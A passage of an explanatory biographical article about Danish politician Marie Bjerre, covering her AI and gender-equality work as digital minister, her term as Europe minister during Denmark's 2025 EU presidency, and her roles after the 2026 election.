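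A further 17 million went to the sandbox and 6 million to age verification and information for parents and children. Technology lessons in schools received 160 million, far more than AI. On data ethics, the parties funded work with companies and a study of data collection by apps, but did not mention the employee monitoring that had worried Bjerre a year earlier.

It was easier to get so many parties to sign because they put off deciding how to spend the 61 million until later in 2024. By July, Bjerre could report that the sandbox was open, initially with guidance on data protection law, and that the state, municipalities and regions had set up a task force on AI in the public sector. In Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål stillet af Udvalget for Digitalisering og It*, she promised the AI plan for the autumn.

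She left the ministry in August, and the plan came out under Stage Olsen in December. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024) puts the February deal's funding at 62.5 million kroner and divides it among a research and advice centre, a platform for Danish language models, and freely available Danish text for training them. The plan also included the task force, which had separate funding.

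### Gender equality

In her speech on taking office, Bjerre also addressed her other portfolio. She said that the right to abortion could not be taken for granted in Europe, criticised Hungary and Poland for restricting it, and called the issue a struggle over values. She also wanted to do something about boys falling behind at school and men failing "at the bottom", which she found at least as unreasonable as women not succeeding at the top.

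In May 2024, the government and several other parties agreed to raise Denmark's limit for abortion on request from 12 to 18 weeks, which was consistent with what Bjerre had said on her first day. But the health minister was responsible for abortion law, and it is unclear from Bjerre's title alone how much of the agreement was her work.

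## What did she do as Europe minister, and what is her role now?

Bjerre left the digital ministry on 29 August 2024 to become Europe minister. The post had been vacant since February 2014, when Nick Hækkerup, the last Danish minister with European affairs in his title, left it. She became responsible for Danish EU policy and for Denmark's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, due to start in July 2025. The country holding the presidency chairs most meetings of the EU's ministers.

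### A post that comes and goes

The presidency was the reason for the post. At a press conference the day before the reshuffle, Frederiksen said that civil servants were already busy preparing, but that a successful presidency also needed "dedicated political resources" (*Mette Frederiksens tale ved pressemøde om nye ministerier*, 2024). ABC News' *Denmark adding 3 new ministers in government reshuffle* also linked the post to the presidency.

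Denmark had twice before appointed a Europe minister ahead of its EU presidency. Bertel Haarder took the post in November 2001, some months before the 2002 presidency, and Nicolai Wammen in October 2011, three months before the 2012 one. Both times the post was dropped a year or two after the presidency ended. The presidency rotates among 27 countries every six months, so Denmark's turn now comes only about every 13 years, and the foreign minister can handle EU policy in between. Bjerre's post lasted 21 months, ending five months after the presidency, although the news site Altinget's headline on her appointment had quoted a description of it as permanent.

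The royal resolution from the Prime Minister's Office transferred "European policy tasks", including the presidency, from the foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, to Bjerre. She did not get her own ministry. The Foreign Ministry's civil servants still did the work, but she led them and was responsible for it, so she was not Løkke Rasmussen's deputy, although she worked in his building. He kept the rest of foreign policy and took over development aid from Dan Jørgensen, Denmark's new member of the European Commission.

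The division also follows from how the EU organises its meetings. Foreign ministers meet in the Foreign Affairs Council, which the EU's foreign policy chief normally chairs. The country holding the EU presidency chairs the General Affairs Council, where Europe ministers prepare the summits of heads of government and deal with enlargement, the long-term budget and the rule of law.

The change may also have been partly a trade between parties, though nobody in the government described it as a swap. Løkke Rasmussen's Moderates gave up EU policy to a Venstre minister on the same day that Venstre gave up the digital ministry to them. Bjerre was a natural choice for Venstre because she had worked in the European Parliament and taken part in the AI Act negotiations.

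### Preparing for the presidency

Her official diary, Udenrigsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2025), shows that in her first five weeks she travelled to Brussels twice, to Strasbourg for a plenary session of the European Parliament, and to Berlin. She also held a video meeting with Olha Stefanishyna, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister responsible for bringing her country into the EU. On Friday 20 September she went through the agenda of the next General Affairs Council with the Folketing's European Affairs Committee, and she attended the council the following Tuesday.

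The rule of law came up at both meetings. Sweden and Finland had just proposed tying EU money more closely to respect for the rule of law, and Brigitte Klintskov Jerkel, a Conservative, asked whether Denmark had turned down a chance to sign the proposal. In her reply, *EUU Alm.del* (2024), Bjerre explained that it came out of a joint meeting of the Swedish and Finnish governments on 16 September, and that they had not invited any other country to sign. The Danish government fully supported the proposal, and she had said so in the committee and again in Brussels. This support committed Denmark to little, but it was consistent with her first speech as a minister, in which she had criticised Hungary, the member state most exposed to such conditions.

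Bjerre also worked on migration. The Danish foreign ministry's *Migration and competitiveness* describes a visit to The Hague, where she met the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, among others. She praised the Dutch government for working, like the Danish one, to let fewer irregular migrants into Europe and to send more of them back. Denmark had long had a strict migration policy at home, and she was looking for allies for that approach before taking the chair.

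On 30 January 2025 she gave the Folketing a written statement on the EU, *Redegørelse om Udviklingen i EU-samarbejdet* (2025). She called 2024 a year of transition, with a new Parliament and a new Commission, and listed the challenges that the institutions were now ready to take up:

- the war in Ukraine
- European security and defence
- preparedness for crises
- competitiveness
- the green and digital transitions
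- migration

Frederiksen had given a similar list five months earlier, but she had started with the green transition, followed by Ukraine. She had also named a new long-term budget and the admission of new members, which depended on each other because more members would mean more claims on the same money. Both subjects belonged to the council that Bjerre would chair.

### In the chair, July to December 2025

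The chair of a council sets the agenda and looks for compromises, but cannot overrule any government. That mattered a great deal for Bjerre, because every government has a veto on enlargement and the long-term budget.

Hungary blocked Ukraine's EU membership negotiations throughout the Danish presidency. The EU had formally opened membership talks in June 2024, but the detailed negotiations proceed in groups of chapters, and every member state has to agree before a group can be opened. Because Hungary refused, Ukraine had not opened a single group by the end of 2025. The presidency had made Ukraine one of its two main priorities and clearly failed to get what it wanted, though a different chair could hardly have changed that. Ukraine doesn't seem to have blamed Bjerre, since it awarded her the Order of Princess Olga, second class, in 2026.

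Governments were also still negotiating the 2028–2034 budget when Cyprus took over the presidency in January 2026. This counts less against the Danish presidency, because the Commission had proposed the budget only in July 2025 and such negotiations usually take about two years. Frederiksen had promised only to help put the framework in place.

The member states also did not resolve their dispute with Hungary over the rule of law. In 2018, the European Parliament had started a procedure against Hungary that can end with a country losing its voting rights. The General Affairs Council is responsible for the hearings. The procedure had not led to any sanction when the Danish presidency ended.

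Bjerre shared responsibility for the presidency with other ministers and officials. Danish ministers chaired the councils in their own fields, and ambassadors and civil servants did much of the bargaining before ministers met. Bjerre knew digital regulation well, for example, but simplifying it was now the job of her successor as digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, who pressed for a delay to parts of the AI Act that autumn.

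### AI and technology after the digital ministry

When the Prime Minister's Office gave Bjerre the EU portfolio, the same order put the regulation of technology companies under the digital ministry. Frederiksen had said the day before that AI could undermine democratic societies if misused and perhaps save lives if used well, for example in treating cancer. She wanted a single minister for the whole digital field and gave the job to someone other than Bjerre.

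Bjerre still took part in public debate on AI. On 14 May 2025 she appeared at the Copenhagen Democracy Summit, an annual conference founded by the former Venstre prime minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen. According to Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Marie Bjerre*, she discussed "Democratic Trust in Artificial Intelligence" with Nanna-Louise Linde of Microsoft. Later that day she joined a closed workshop on democracy and technology, whose participants included Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament and critic of the power of large technology companies.

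The programme shows that the organisers still regarded her as someone to ask about AI nine months after she had left the field. It lists only names and titles, so it does not show whether her views had changed since she defended the AI Act in the Folketing. Her January 2025 statement does not show this either, since it includes the digital transition among Europe's tasks but does not single out AI.

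### The 2026 election and the end of the post

Bjerre kept her North Jutland seat in Denmark's general election on 24 March 2026, but Torsten Schack Pedersen, a Venstre colleague from the same constituency, lost his. According to dknyt's *FV26* (2026), both she and Preben Bang Henriksen won more votes than he did. Schack Pedersen had become minister for civil security and emergency preparedness in the same reshuffle that made Bjerre Europe minister. Venstre's group chairman was also voted out.

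Frederiksen handed in the government's resignation the next day. Danish ministers stay on until a new government is ready, which took ten weeks this time, so Bjerre was an acting minister from 25 March to 3 June. Acting ministers keep daily business going but are not supposed to start anything politically important. *Marie Bjerre*, in the speaker list for that year's Copenhagen Democracy Summit, lists her as an acting minister.

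Her chances of staying on depended on whether Venstre would join the next government. In mid-April Troels Lund Poulsen did not see joining as an obvious step, dknyt reported. Frederiksen then formed a centre-left minority coalition of her Social Democrats and three other parties, according to Reuters' *Lars Lokke Rasmussen remains Denmark's foreign minister in new government* (2026). The other three were the Socialist People's Party, the Social Liberals and the Moderates.

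The royal resolution of 3 June from Statsministeriet dismissed Bjerre along with the other Venstre ministers and returned her responsibilities to Løkke Rasmussen, who remained foreign minister. With the presidency over, the government had no pressing need for a separate Europe minister.

The same document made Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen minister for civil security and emergency preparedness, Schack Pedersen's old post. Her ministry's tasks included cybersecurity. Bech-Nielsen had spent much of 2023 questioning Bjerre, who was now in opposition, about surveillance and AI.

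### Her role in December 2026

Bjerre is now an ordinary member of the Folketing and Venstre's spokesperson on legal affairs, food, animal welfare, and nature and the environment. She is also a substitute member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU. The assembly consists of members of national parliaments, and substitutes stand in for absent full members. The assembly's *Ms Marie BJERRE (Denmark, ALDE)* gives 22 June 2026 as the start of her mandate. She is an alternate on its migration committee and its committee on culture, science, education and media.

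Her work at home soon became much harder. As spokesperson, she spent weeks of the summer negotiating the last details of the fertiliser law, which regulates nitrogen from farming. Venstre's leadership supported it, although many farmers, traditionally the party's core voters, were furious. The Folketing passed it on 3 September, with five Venstre members voting against the party line, according to B.T.'s *Folketinget vedtager omstridt lov om kvælstofregulering* (2026).

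Bjerre was close to tears when she spoke in the debate, which annoyed her a little afterwards. In a Politiken interview, *Jeg kigger op i himlen, som er så blå* (2026), she described a week in which she had been sad, angry and afraid of what would happen to Denmark. She thought one fellow politician had shown no restraint. In 2022 she had promised that Venstre would accept a climate tax on farming if it met certain conditions. The fertiliser law was a harder test of that position because she now had to defend a finished, detailed law against members of her own party.

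She expected discipline in smaller matters too. A week after the vote, as environment spokesperson, she criticised Amanda Heitmann, a newly elected Venstre member, for signing a citizens' petition for better control of wastewater, according to B.T.'s *Nyvalgt V-politiker underskriver borgerforslag og får intern kritik* (2026).

The split over fertiliser led indirectly to her newest job. After the vote, Lund Poulsen got the party's national board to back a rule that members must follow the party line in future. Bang Henriksen, Venstre's legal spokesperson for several years, could not guarantee that he would, and the party expelled him in October. He now sits as an independent. On 10 November the parliamentary group made Bjerre legal spokesperson in his place, and she passed her culture portfolio to Trine Jepsen.

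The job suits a former attorney, but she also gave Jyllands-Posten a political reason for wanting it. As a liberal, she sees legal affairs as central because it concerns "the balance between citizen and state". Her record on that balance is mixed. In 2023 she worried about employers monitoring their staff but defended the state's use of combined registers to find benefit fraud. Her new role also covers an AI question she dealt with as minister, live face recognition by police. The EU's limits on it do not bind Denmark, so any limits must come from Danish law.

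Three days after her appointment, Bjerre defended Stephanie Lose, the party's deputy leader. Several local chairmen had attacked Lose on the eve of the party congress, blaming her for poor contact between members and the leadership in parliament, for her part in the fertiliser dispute and for very bad polls. Some were thinking of leaving the party. Bjerre called the criticism "completely unreasonable" on X and wrote that she knew nobody who worked such long hours (Martinsen, 2026, *Reagerer efter kritik af V-næstformand*). She had been just as loyal in 2023, when the leadership dropped her from the government.

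In early December she gave an interview about schools and day care, which were outside all her portfolios. Speaking to Lasse Momme of Jyllands-Posten in *Hun gider ikke høre mere om »pissedårlig opdragelse«* (2026), she rejected the idea that bad parenting was the real problem in Danish schools. She blamed what she called "pylrestaten", roughly the mollycoddling state, and argued that schools and day-care centres push too much responsibility on to others.
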